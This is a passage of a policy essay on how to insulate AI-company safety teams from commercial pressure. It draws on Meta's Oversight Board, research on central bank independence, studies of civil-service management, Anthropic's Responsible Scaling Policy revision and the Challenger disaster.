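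In July 2026, two members of Meta's Oversight Board recommended its model to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). They called for bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and published reasons for every decision. They wanted these bodies to apply standards that a company can't change when they become inconvenient, and thought that even Anthropic, whose outside trust appoints directors, fell short. They reported that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part.

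The Board calculated that percentage itself, counting a small change to a notice the same as a major change of policy. It had no say in the biggest change of recent years. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme and loosen its content rules. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*, one of the Board's co-chairs said the changes came as a surprise, and a coalition of more than 250 organisations urged all the members to resign. They stayed, and that April the Board rebuked Meta for acting "hastily".

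Meta let the Oversight Board decide how the company's rules applied to particular posts, but kept the power to choose the rules. An AI company could similarly never interfere with its safety team's test results, but rewrite the thresholds when a model crossed one.

The Board's funding has a similar gap. *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (Paul and Wang, 2025) reports that Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, which protects the Board's operational independence. Meta can't punish a ruling by taking that money back, but it decides whether to pay in more. In May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028 (CNA, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*). The Board will need another payment to continue after that, which gives it some reason to keep Meta happy.

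Timing would be a greater problem for an AI version of the Oversight Board, which mostly reviews what Meta has already done. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board criticised the company for removing content linked to the American "No Kings" protests and the Brazilian election, which Meta blamed on technical glitches. Meta can restore a post, even if the vote has passed by then, but an AI company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A forum for AI releases would need to question the company before the release. Some parliaments already question ministers in advance. Bovens notes that ministers may have to justify their position to a committee before they leave for negotiations in Brussels.

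## Insulation as protection from short-term pressure: the evidence from central banks

Tucker's best reason for giving power to unelected officials was that politicians would be tempted to break useful promises. Economists developed this argument for monetary policy, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) set out its standard form.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, the best option is to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it won't pay for any, but people know it will once families live there, so they build the houses and the army engineers later build the dams. The announcement would have kept the plain empty if anyone had believed it. Patents pose a similar problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains most if every manufacturer can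 copy it, but if a government allowed this, there would soon be fewer new inventions.

The government in these examples may be honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stressed that it may weigh the whole future correctly each time it decides and still do worse than one bound by a rule, because people acted earlier on what they expected it to do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, added that the problem arises even when all households are identical, so it doesn't depend on conflicting interests. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize, partly for this work, called it a problem of time consistency.

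Inflation became the most influential example. Employers and workers set wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls for a while. A government that has promised stable prices will therefore want to break its promise once wages are set. Workers and employers can foresee this, so they build higher inflation into wages from the start. Prices rise quickly, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

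### A pledge that earns 5 and costs 3

The same thing can happen to an AI company. Suppose it pledges to delay any model that its safety team finds dangerous. If people believe the pledge, regulators are less strict with the company, cautious customers sign contracts and good researchers join. Suppose this trust is worth 5 to the company, and that it loses 3 in sales and competitive position if it keeps the pledge when a dangerous model appears. These numbers are invented and cover only the company's own gains and losses.

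| What happens | Trust | Cost of delay | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the pledge and the company keeps it | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| People believe the pledge and the company breaks it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Nobody believes the pledge and the company ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company would like to make the pledge, since keeping it leaves a gain of 2. But by the time the dangerous model is ready, the contracts are signed and the researchers have joined. The company then gets 5 by releasing the model and 2 by delaying it, so it releases. Anyone who foresees this won't believe the pledge, and the company ends up with 0.

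If an outside body will enforce the pledge, people can believe it, and the company gets 2. Even a purely selfish company should therefore be willing to pay up to 2 for a body it can't overrule, so this argument for insulation doesn't require the company to care about safety.

A company gains from having an enforcer only if trust is worth more to it than the cost of delay. If trust were worth 2 and delay cost 3, the company would lose 1 by keeping its pledge and wouldn't want an enforcer, even if the public would be much safer with one. Companies may volunteer for some insulation, but they have no selfish reason to accept as much as the public needs.

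Perhaps the company's reputation could make an enforcer unnecessary. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) works out when this is possible. In its model, the policymaker's loss in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much surprise inflation helps. If expectations are fixed, the loss is lowest when π = b/a. But people can work this out and expect b/a, so the country gets that much inflation without the benefit of a surprise. A binding rule of zero inflation would be better.

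Suppose instead that people trust the policymaker until it breaks its rule, and then expect inflation of b/a for one period. Breaking a rule of zero inflation gains the policymaker b²/2a now and loses it b²/2a in the next period. Because a loss next period matters less than a gain today, the policymaker breaks the rule. Reputation can support only a weaker rule, with inflation of at least (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the value today of one unit next period. For example, if inflation without a rule would be 10%, a patient policymaker with a q of 0.9 can credibly promise about 0.5%, while an impatient one with a q of 0.5 can promise only about 3.3%.

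In the AI example, suppose the same choice comes up with every new model and a company that breaks its pledge never regains trust. Breaking the pledge then yields 5 once, while keeping it yields 2 every time, so the company keeps it if q is at least 0.6. A company's q may be lower than that if it expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry, or if it might run out of money. Reputation therefore gives companies the least reason to keep a pledge to delay when competition is most intense, which is also when the pledge matters most.

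### An official who worries more than the public

Kydland and Prescott argued for rules, which don't strictly need an independent body. But nobody can write a rule that covers every future recession or every future AI model. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued instead that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable prices, relative to employment, than society does.

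Barro and Gordon's formula shows why it helps to have an official who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she thinks inflation is twice as bad as the public does, she will choose half as much of it, b/(2a) instead of b/a, and people will expect her to. She doesn't need unusual willpower, because surprise inflation tempts her less than it would tempt most people.

In that simple model, society should appoint the person most averse to inflation. Rogoff added supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, which raise prices and unemployment together. An official who is extremely averse to inflation will fight the price rise and let unemployment swing more than the public would like. Rogoff concluded that the ideal official gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight.

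At an AI company, the equivalent of Rogoff's official would be a head of safety who worries more about catastrophe than most people do and has the final say over releases. Outsiders could predict that she would delay a dangerous model. But she might also hold a model back for too long when delay was itself dangerous, for example if criminals were exploiting a flaw in hospital software and the unreleased model was the best tool for finding and repairing such flaws.

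One response is to give an ordinary official a stricter target. According to *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, this can remove the excess inflation without making employment more variable, at least where a rise in unemployment doesn't persist. If the best inflation rate is 2% and the bank tends to overshoot by 3 points, the government sets a target of −1%. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, replied that a strict official can still be useful if the temptation to inflate varies in ways that no target or contract can fully allow for. AI seems closer to the situation they describe, because the pressure to release a model changes whenever a rival releases one. A stricter target also requires a reliable way to measure whether it has been met.

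Rogoff's remedy also assumes that the government will leave the official alone. Once wage contracts are signed, politicians will complain that she is too strict and may want to replace her. If they can do so easily, people will expect it, and her appointment won't lower their expectations of inflation. The appointment helps only if removing her is harder than breaking the original promise of low inflation.

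### Did independence lower inflation?

In a classic study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Alesina and Summers found no clear relationship between independence and growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to require sacrificing either growth or jobs.

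But these were only 16 countries, and they differed in many other ways. When Cukierman and colleagues applied their index of legal independence to a larger group, they found the same pattern among industrial countries but not among developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover rate of central bank governors predicted inflation better than legal independence did.

A bigger difficulty is that a country where people hate inflation may make its central bank independent and also have low inflation for other reasons. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a government that let prices rise rapidly would have been in trouble whatever the central bank's legal status. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that the decisive opposition to inflation came from banks and other financial firms. Countries where these firms opposed inflation and had enough political influence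 had both independent central banks and low inflation. Once he accounted for that opposition, independence no longer predicted inflation in his sample of rich countries.

In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, Campillo and Miron (1997) also found that central bank independence did little to explain differences in average inflation across 62 countries from 1973 to 1994, after allowing for factors such as openness to trade, political instability, government debt and earlier inflation. This seriously challenges the classic result, but it doesn't show that independence has no effect, because legal indices measure actual independence poorly, and a poor measure makes a real effect look smaller.

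*Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) is a meta-analysis of 59 studies. It found that studies with clear results were more likely to be published, but a link between more independence and lower inflation remained after correcting for this bias. Publication bias is therefore less likely to explain the link. However, most of the studies compared countries that had chosen their own institutions, and combining the studies doesn't remove that flaw.

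Recent research avoids this problem by studying pressure on a single central bank. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel used presidential archives to record more than 800 personal interactions between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. A meeting isn't necessarily pressure, since presidents also consult the Fed in a crisis. Drechsel therefore used an episode with clear motives to separate pressure from ordinary contact in a statistical model of the economy. Recordings and diaries show that Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election.

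He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by roughly 7 or 8%, with no clear effect on economic activity. This is close to Kydland and Prescott's prediction of more inflation with no lasting gain in jobs. The result depends heavily on one president and one chairman, and 1971 was unusual in other ways, including the end of the dollar's link to gold. Binder (2018) found that about 10% of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

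Together, this evidence makes it likely that political pressure raises inflation and that protection from pressure lowers it. It is much less clear that a charter provides that protection, since the Fed had legal independence when Burns gave way. If Posen is right, an independent body also needs powerful outsiders who will object when someone attacks it. An AI safety team might find such allies among insurers, large customers or the company's own researchers.

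The evidence is also weak that independence earns trust, which made the pledge worth 5. If people believe an independent bank's promises, they should expect lower inflation as soon as the bank announces it, and the bank should need only a mild recession to achieve it. Yet Germany had two big recessions after 1980, even though its central bank had as good a reputation as any, and Debelle and Fischer's estimates imply that lowering inflation did more economic damage there than in the United States. Independent central banks may keep inflation low because strict people run them, and benefit little from being believed in advance. Similarly, if an AI company insulates its safety team, outsiders may not trust the team until it has stopped something.

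### A target that nobody can see

A central bank's promise about inflation is unusually easy to check, because a statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month and the bank can't edit the figure. In Barro and Gordon's model, people punish a broken promise in the next period because they can see that inflation was higher than promised.

AI companies promise to prevent events that are rare even without precautions. Suppose a company set a limit of a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. If the true chance were ten times higher, the model would still have about a 99% chance of going ten years without contributing to one. The public could therefore learn almost nothing from a good record about whether the company had kept to the limit. People also disagree about what the limit should be, and much of the evidence comes from tests that the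 company designs and runs.

This weakens both remedies. A company's reputation can't suffer for missing a target if nobody can tell that it missed. A strict head of safety may help, but good luck could hide her mistakes from her for years, whereas a central banker who is too strict soon sees unemployment rise.

It is easier to check what a company does than how much risk it creates. An outsider can check whether it gave testers four weeks, published the report, or waited for a second opinion before release. Pledges to take such steps are closer to an inflation target, and an independent body could enforce them now. They don't guarantee that a model is safe, but they make it harder for a company to use uncertain test results to hide a broken promise.

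AI companies also have rivals. The Fed alone sets American monetary policy, so keeping its promise doesn't give a less careful institution control of the dollar. An AI company that delays a model may lose its place to a competitor that has made no pledge. In the example, a close rival might raise the cost of delay from 3 to 6, leaving the company worse off by 1 if it keeps its pledge. Whether the public should still want the delay depends on how dangerous both companies' models are. The problem may then be a bad pledge as well as the temptation to break it.

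### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains a general pledge to pause unilaterally.

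Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but moved security strong enough to resist government hackers into its recommendations for the industry. It still pledged to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. First, if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay if necessary to match their protections. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, reaching version 3.3 by late May.

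Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen and said it wanted to prepare for it.

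Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. One company might be unable to achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone, since even a RAND study called the highest security standard "currently not possible". The thresholds were also much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

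Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had put "distortive pressure" on Anthropic's assessments of risk, a reason for the change that matters even more for safety teams. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A pledge to act on a finding gives everyone who dislikes the action a reason to influence the finding. A company can reduce this pressure by weakening the pledge, as Anthropic did, or by protecting the people who make the finding. If it wants a strong pledge, it probably needs to protect those people first.

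Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that admitting the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the policy, but argued that people had relied on the old pledge and that future coordination would be harder. He quoted an Anthropic researcher who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specific examples.

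The old pledge was never absolute. As thezvi noted, version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The company could also revise the whole policy. Karnofsky accepted that people could still easily think the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

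This partly resembles Kydland and Prescott's story. Anthropic gained some trust from a pledge that looked firm, then withdrew it before it became very burdensome to keep. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it said it could provide at reasonable cost, but dropped the promises that might have required it to pause for years. Barro and Gordon's model predicts this pattern, because reputation can support a modest promise more easily than a demanding one. But the pattern would look the same if Anthropic had honestly concluded that the demanding promises were mistakes. Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment about a fast-changing field can make it harder to do the right thing later, and Rogoff's case for a finite weight rests on a similar worry.

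Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause when it became inconvenient, or drop the pledge openly. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months, but pointed out that the company would still largely be "grading its own homework". The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* was harsher, describing the change as part of a trend and noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release models they themselves judged highly dangerous.

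Anthropic could also have kept the escape clause and let someone else decide when to use it. It would have had to convince a body with nothing to gain from the release that a rival was going ahead without equivalent safeguards. If that body published its reasons, observers could have told whether circumstances had changed or Anthropic had given in to pressure. Version 3.0 takes a small step in this direction. If an argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need the consent of the board and of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve it. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Anthropic wrote that, for the industry as a whole, it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

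## Expert staff or political control: the evidence from government agencies

Governments protect central banks mainly so that the banks can keep promises. They protect ordinary civil servants partly because people who expect to lose their jobs at the next election have little reason to become good at their work. But a minister who can't replace her officials has to work with some who disagree with her.

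Anyone who delegates a decision to an expert faces a trade-off between expertise and loyalty. The expert may use her knowledge for her own ends, so her superior prefers an expert who shares his goals.

Suppose a legislature wants a reservoir's water as close as possible to a target level, and the weather will push it 10 cm too high or 10 cm too low with equal chance. An official who can't forecast the weather can only leave the gates alone, so the level is always 10 cm off. An expert could correct it exactly, but she likes boating and wants the water 4 cm above the target. If the legislature lets her adjust the level by up to 10 cm, she will lower high water by only 6 cm, leaving it 4 cm above the target, and raise low water by the full 10 cm, bringing it to the target. The average miss is 2 cm, compared with 10 cm under the official.

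If the expert wants the water 12 cm too high, the average miss with the same limit is 6 cm. If she wants it 20 cm too high, the average miss is 10 cm, and the legislature gains nothing from her knowledge.

### Why the experts tend to have strong views

The reservoir example simplifies the model that Gailmard and Patty (2007) used in *Slackers and Zealots* to study where expert officials come from. In their model, an official starts out ignorant and decides whether to make the effort to learn the job. Much of what she would learn, such as how the agency keeps its records, is worth little to other employers. She can work for the government for two periods, but by the second she could earn more elsewhere. Officials are either "zealots", who care about the policy itself, or "slackers", who care only about their pay and how much effort they make.

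Slackers never become experts, because the government wouldn't pay them more for it, and they leave for better-paid jobs after the first period. A zealot may learn, because knowledge helps her move policy towards what she wants. But the model assumes that one period of influence isn't worth the effort, so she needs to expect both a secure job and more freedom to make decisions once she is an expert. Security isn't enough if she would spend a long career carrying out other people's decisions, and without it she might lose her job before she could use her freedom.

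So either nobody becomes an expert and the legislature lets officials decide nothing, or all the experts are zealots. Civil service reformers had hoped for skilled officials with no political agenda, but in this model such people have no reason to acquire the skill. Rogoff wanted governments to choose a central banker with unusually strong views about inflation, whereas Gailmard and Patty's experts have strong views about policy even if nobody chooses them for that reason.

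The expert outcome breaks down if jobs are insecure, if outside pay is much higher, or if officials want something very different from what the legislature wants. More surprisingly, it also breaks down if nearly every recruit is a zealot, because each can then take a better-paid outside job and trust her replacement to be just as committed.

The model excludes bonuses for expertise, an assumption that fits the American civil service better than an AI company. A company could pay a tester with no strong views to become an expert. However, Gailmard and Patty note that such payments don't work if the employer can't observe whether someone made the effort to learn. A chief executive who can't judge a safety test may be in that position.

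AI expertise is also easier to take elsewhere. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled agencies overseen by politicians who can't commit to not interfering, and concluded that the right personnel policy depends heavily on what the staff's expertise is worth in the private sector. A tester who has learned to find dangerous capabilities can use that skill at a rival company, so she needs less job security to make learning it worthwhile. But her employer will find it harder to keep her.

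### American programmes under appointees and career managers

American reformers made a similar argument in 1883, when the Pendleton Act began to replace political patronage with appointment on merit. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) tested whether career managers run government programmes better than political appointees. He used scores from George W. Bush's budget office, which graded federal programmes from 0 to 100. Budget examiners and agency staff answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, and results counted for half of the score.

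Lewis collected scores for 614 programmes and the biographies of the 245 bureau chiefs who ran them. Programmes run by career managers averaged about 70, compared with 64 for those under Senate-confirmed appointees and 59 for those under other political appointees. After he allowed for differences such as the type and size of programme, those under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower, a gap large enough to move a programme from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

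Experience explained much of the difference. Chiefs who had previously worked in the bureau scored 4 to 6 points higher, and each extra ten months in charge added 2 to 2.5 points, although this benefit eventually levelled off. Career managers had served for 38 months on average, and appointees for 20 months or less. Appointees had more private business experience, but this made no measurable difference to the scores.

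Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. This result bears most directly on insulation, although only 7% of the programmes had such chiefs. Agencies with fixed terms may differ in other ways that raise their scores.

Political experience did help appointees with one part of the job. Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored roughly 13 to 15 points higher on whether the programme had a clear purpose and a good design. AI safety teams may similarly need to understand what executives are deciding, because testers who do are more likely to run tests that bear on the decision.

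Nobody assigned managers to programmes at random, so the managers may not account for the whole gap. Presidents might send appointees to the hardest programmes, for example. Lewis controlled for several signs of difficulty, and a further statistical test showed no evidence that such selection had distorted his estimates, but these tests can miss things. Some appointees might also have wanted their programmes to fail, especially Republicans running programmes that Democrats had created. If this explained the gap, it should have shrunk when Lewis left out programmes from periods of full Democratic control, but it grew.

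The scores are a weaker point because programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, so politics may have influenced the grading. If the graders favoured the president's own appointees, the true gap would be larger than the one Lewis found. But when he used the broad published categories, from "ineffective" to "effective", he couldn't detect a difference between appointees and career managers. The scores also don't measure loyalty. A president elected to change an agency's direction might accept a management score five points lower to get a chief who would make that change.

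The reason for choosing an appointee also matters. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the work to 1,016 programmes and separated people who had come from the president's campaign or party from other appointees. To identify the most trustworthy scores, they used a survey asking officials how well the grades reflected real differences between programmes in their agency (Vanderbilt University, 2019). Campaign and party appointees did worse than both career managers and other appointees. Their abstract, reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013), adds that such appointments "arguably" improve accountability. These results don't necessarily count against a chief executive hiring an outsider to run a safety team, unless the outsider is chosen mainly for loyalty.

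### Freedom to work in Nigeria and Ghana

While the American study compares different kinds of manager, Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied how much freedom managers gave officials in Nigeria. In 2006 and 2007, the Nigerian government had sent engineers and members of civil society groups to check the progress of public projects. Rasul and Rogger used the inspectors' findings on about 4,700 projects, mostly boreholes, dams, buildings and roads, at 63 organisations. Only 31% of the projects were complete, and work on 38% had never begun.

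They combined this with a survey of managers in the same organisations. The World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better* describes the two things they measured. An organisation scored highly for autonomy if its officials could influence policy and had flexibility in how they met its goals. It scored highly for incentives and monitoring if it collected and reviewed performance figures and rewarded staff for good ones.

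*Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) reports that organisations in Nigeria with autonomy scores one standard deviation higher were 16% more likely to complete a project. A similar study of 3,628 projects in Ghana found that they were 27% more likely to do so. But organisations with monitoring scores one standard deviation higher were 16% less likely to start a project in Nigeria and 8% less likely in Ghana.

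Several organisations often built the same kind of project, so Rasul and Rogger could compare dams with other dams instead of with training courses. Officials in Nigeria also had little control over where they worked, which makes it less likely that the best ones had all moved to the freest organisations. But a talented director might trust her staff and also get dams built for other reasons. A randomised experiment with procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, gives better evidence about cause and effect. Another problem with the Ghanaian data is that they come from the organisations' own progress reports.

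These studies also measured something different from insulation, since an organisation could give its engineers plenty of freedom while the minister could still dismiss its head on a whim. The results are more useful as a warning about how to manage a protected team. According to the World Bank's summary, performance incentives were associated with especially poor results on complex projects, as one would expect if people concentrate on whatever their managers count. A company that rewards testers for the number of evaluations they finish may get many shallow ones.

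### Drift and binding one's successors

A protected team may use its freedom to pursue its own aims instead of its mandate. This is called drift. In the reservoir example, drift is the 2 cm that the legislature accepts in return for the expert's knowledge. It can be much larger if she also ignores the 10 cm limit. In *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, Gailmard studied officials who can overstep their formal limits at some cost to themselves. Written limits therefore work only if breaking them is risky, which requires someone who can notice when they are broken.

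It would be hard to notice an AI safety team drifting from its mandate. Suppose a company creates a team to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and two years later the team is also delaying releases because it thinks competition between AI companies is dangerous. The team may have abandoned its mandate, or it may have learned that competition is the main reason safeguards are weak. The team knows the most about which explanation is right, but it also has an interest in the answer. Drift isn't inevitable, however. Rasul and colleagues found no evidence that more autonomy went with more corruption or lower productivity.

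Politicians may also protect an agency for reasons unrelated to expertise. Terry Moe's "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) argued that the people who create an agency know their opponents will eventually take power, so they add rules to stop those opponents from controlling it. Opponents who have a say in the design add their own rules to weaken the agency. Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) applied this reasoning to American agencies and argued that Congress was more likely to insulate an agency when it distrusted the president who would run it. In Lewis's later study of programme scores, programmes created when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency scored about 4 points lower, which is consistent with Moe's claim that opponents' rules weaken agencies.

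Moe's account complicates the argument from central banks, because the same rule, such as a long fixed term for the head of an agency, can serve two purposes. It can make a government better off by limiting its own future choices, as Kydland and Prescott describe. It can also let politicians constrain people who disagree with them and who may have won an election on that disagreement. An AI company's founders might similarly protect a safety team because they expect investors to replace them. That could preserve a sensible policy, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes about which risks matter.

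### Safety as everyone's job

A safety team can also be too separate to be useful. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, the policy writer Dean Ball defended OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its Superalignment team, which had worked on how to control very powerful AI systems. Ball argued that separate safety teams tend to "corrode healthy institutions". In his view, they become internal police, engineers stop cooperating with them, and managers learn to discount their warnings. They may also miss dangers that the engineers would have seen, because they are removed from much of the work.

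Ball quoted the safety scientist Sidney Dekker, who thinks that as safety departments grow, safety changes from an ethical responsibility of the people doing the work into "bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". On this view, engineers start checking whether they have filled in the form instead of whether a design is dangerous. Ball thinks the safety teams involved in the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had focused too much on compliance. He would rather spread safety staff across the teams that build the models, although he accepted that some central oversight is essential.

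This is a good argument about who should make a model safe. The people who train it know its weaknesses, and a safeguard they design from the start will probably work better than one another department adds at the end. A reader replied to Ball that Superalignment had been this sort of team, a research project with no watchdog role. If so, disbanding it is little evidence of whether a company needs a separate team to check its models.

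Checking is different because it can require someone to object. Suppose safety is part of every engineer's job, and twelve engineers each have a worry about a model due for release on Friday. Each worry alone is too small to justify a delay, and each engineer's manager wants the model finished. Nobody has the job of considering the worries together, and anyone who tries is neglecting her own work. If the model later causes harm, the company will also struggle to work out who should have spoken up, which is Bovens's problem of many hands.

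Ball's examples can also support the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that managers ignored concerns that safety staff raised before both of NASA's space shuttle disasters. He took this as evidence that separate safety teams get ignored, but it could equally mean that these teams had too little power. Without them, managers might have received fewer warnings.

A company can get much of what Ball wants without giving up a separate check. Its testers could sit with the engineers and attend their meetings, while someone outside the project decides the testers' pay and promotion. The engineers would still be responsible for building safeguards. Some testers would become friends with the engineers and go easy on them, but testers who never meet the engineers will miss problems, however independent they are.

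### Testers who are afraid of AI

Many people take jobs in AI safety because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. Gailmard and Patty would call them zealots, and their model suggests that this is an advantage for difficult work. A worried tester has a reason to spend another week trying to draw out a dangerous capability after the standard tests have found nothing. Managers would struggle to get this extra effort through pay alone, because it is hard to observe. She may also turn down a better-paid job building products.

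But she will make them only if she thinks her findings will affect what the company does. This is a problem for the idea that a safety team should be free to measure and publish but have no veto. If executives routinely ignore the findings, motivated testers have little reason to stay. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left after disagreeing with management about safety and wrote that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for future models. His departure is consistent with the model, though a single case is weak evidence. Requiring executives to answer findings in writing would therefore help keep good staff as well as hold executives accountable.

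A worried tester's effort may be more reliable than her judgement. Suppose that a test result is five times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. After seeing that result, someone who began with a 1% suspicion that the model is dangerous should raise it to about 5%, while someone who began at 20% should raise it to about 56%. Both would be reasoning correctly. If everyone who applies for the job starts near 20%, agreement among ten testers is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who started with different views.

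Fear may also affect when she stops testing. She might check a reassuring result three times but accept an alarming one immediately. The table below uses invented numbers to show the consequences, assuming one model in ten is dangerous.

| | Worried tester | Relaxed tester |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models that she flags | 95% | 60% |
| Share of safe models that she flags | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if she flags it | 21% | 57% |
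| Chance that a model is dangerous if she clears it | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The worried tester misses far fewer dangerous models, and her clean reports are much more reliable. But about four in five of her warnings are false alarms, and after several of these, executives may ignore the next warning. Replacing her with the relaxed tester would be a mistake, because that tester misses 40% of the dangerous models. The company could instead ask someone less worried to repeat the tests behind each warning, and require both testers to decide in advance what result would change their minds.

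Executives have strong views too. People who found AI companies usually expect large benefits from AI, and their fortunes depend on releasing it. A chief executive who delegates to people who share his aims, as is natural, will tend to hire a tester who is relaxed about risk, and her clean reports deserve less trust than those of a more worried tester.

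## Safety checkers inside the organisation they check

Most of the people who test frontier models work for the company that wants to release them. NASA's safety staff, Boeing's in-house certifiers and the risk officers of large banks have been in a similar position, and investigators have studied some of their failures in unusual detail.

A checker in this position may give in to pressure and keep quiet about a problem because she fears for her job. She may also be captured, meaning that she comes to serve the interests of the people she is supposed to check. The economist George Stigler made this idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries tend to get the regulation they want. Capture can result from money, the hope of a better job, friendship, or years of relying on the other side for information. A rule against retaliation helps a checker who is afraid to report a problem, but it does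 little about capture, because a captured checker may no longer think there is a problem to report.

### Challenger and the silent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it.

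The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the space shuttle Challenger accident, heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference with Thiokol, and none of them were on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. This complicates Dean Ball's claim that managers ignored safety staff before both shuttle disasters. Before Challenger, managers overruled engineers who worked on the boosters, and the official safety staff barely took part.

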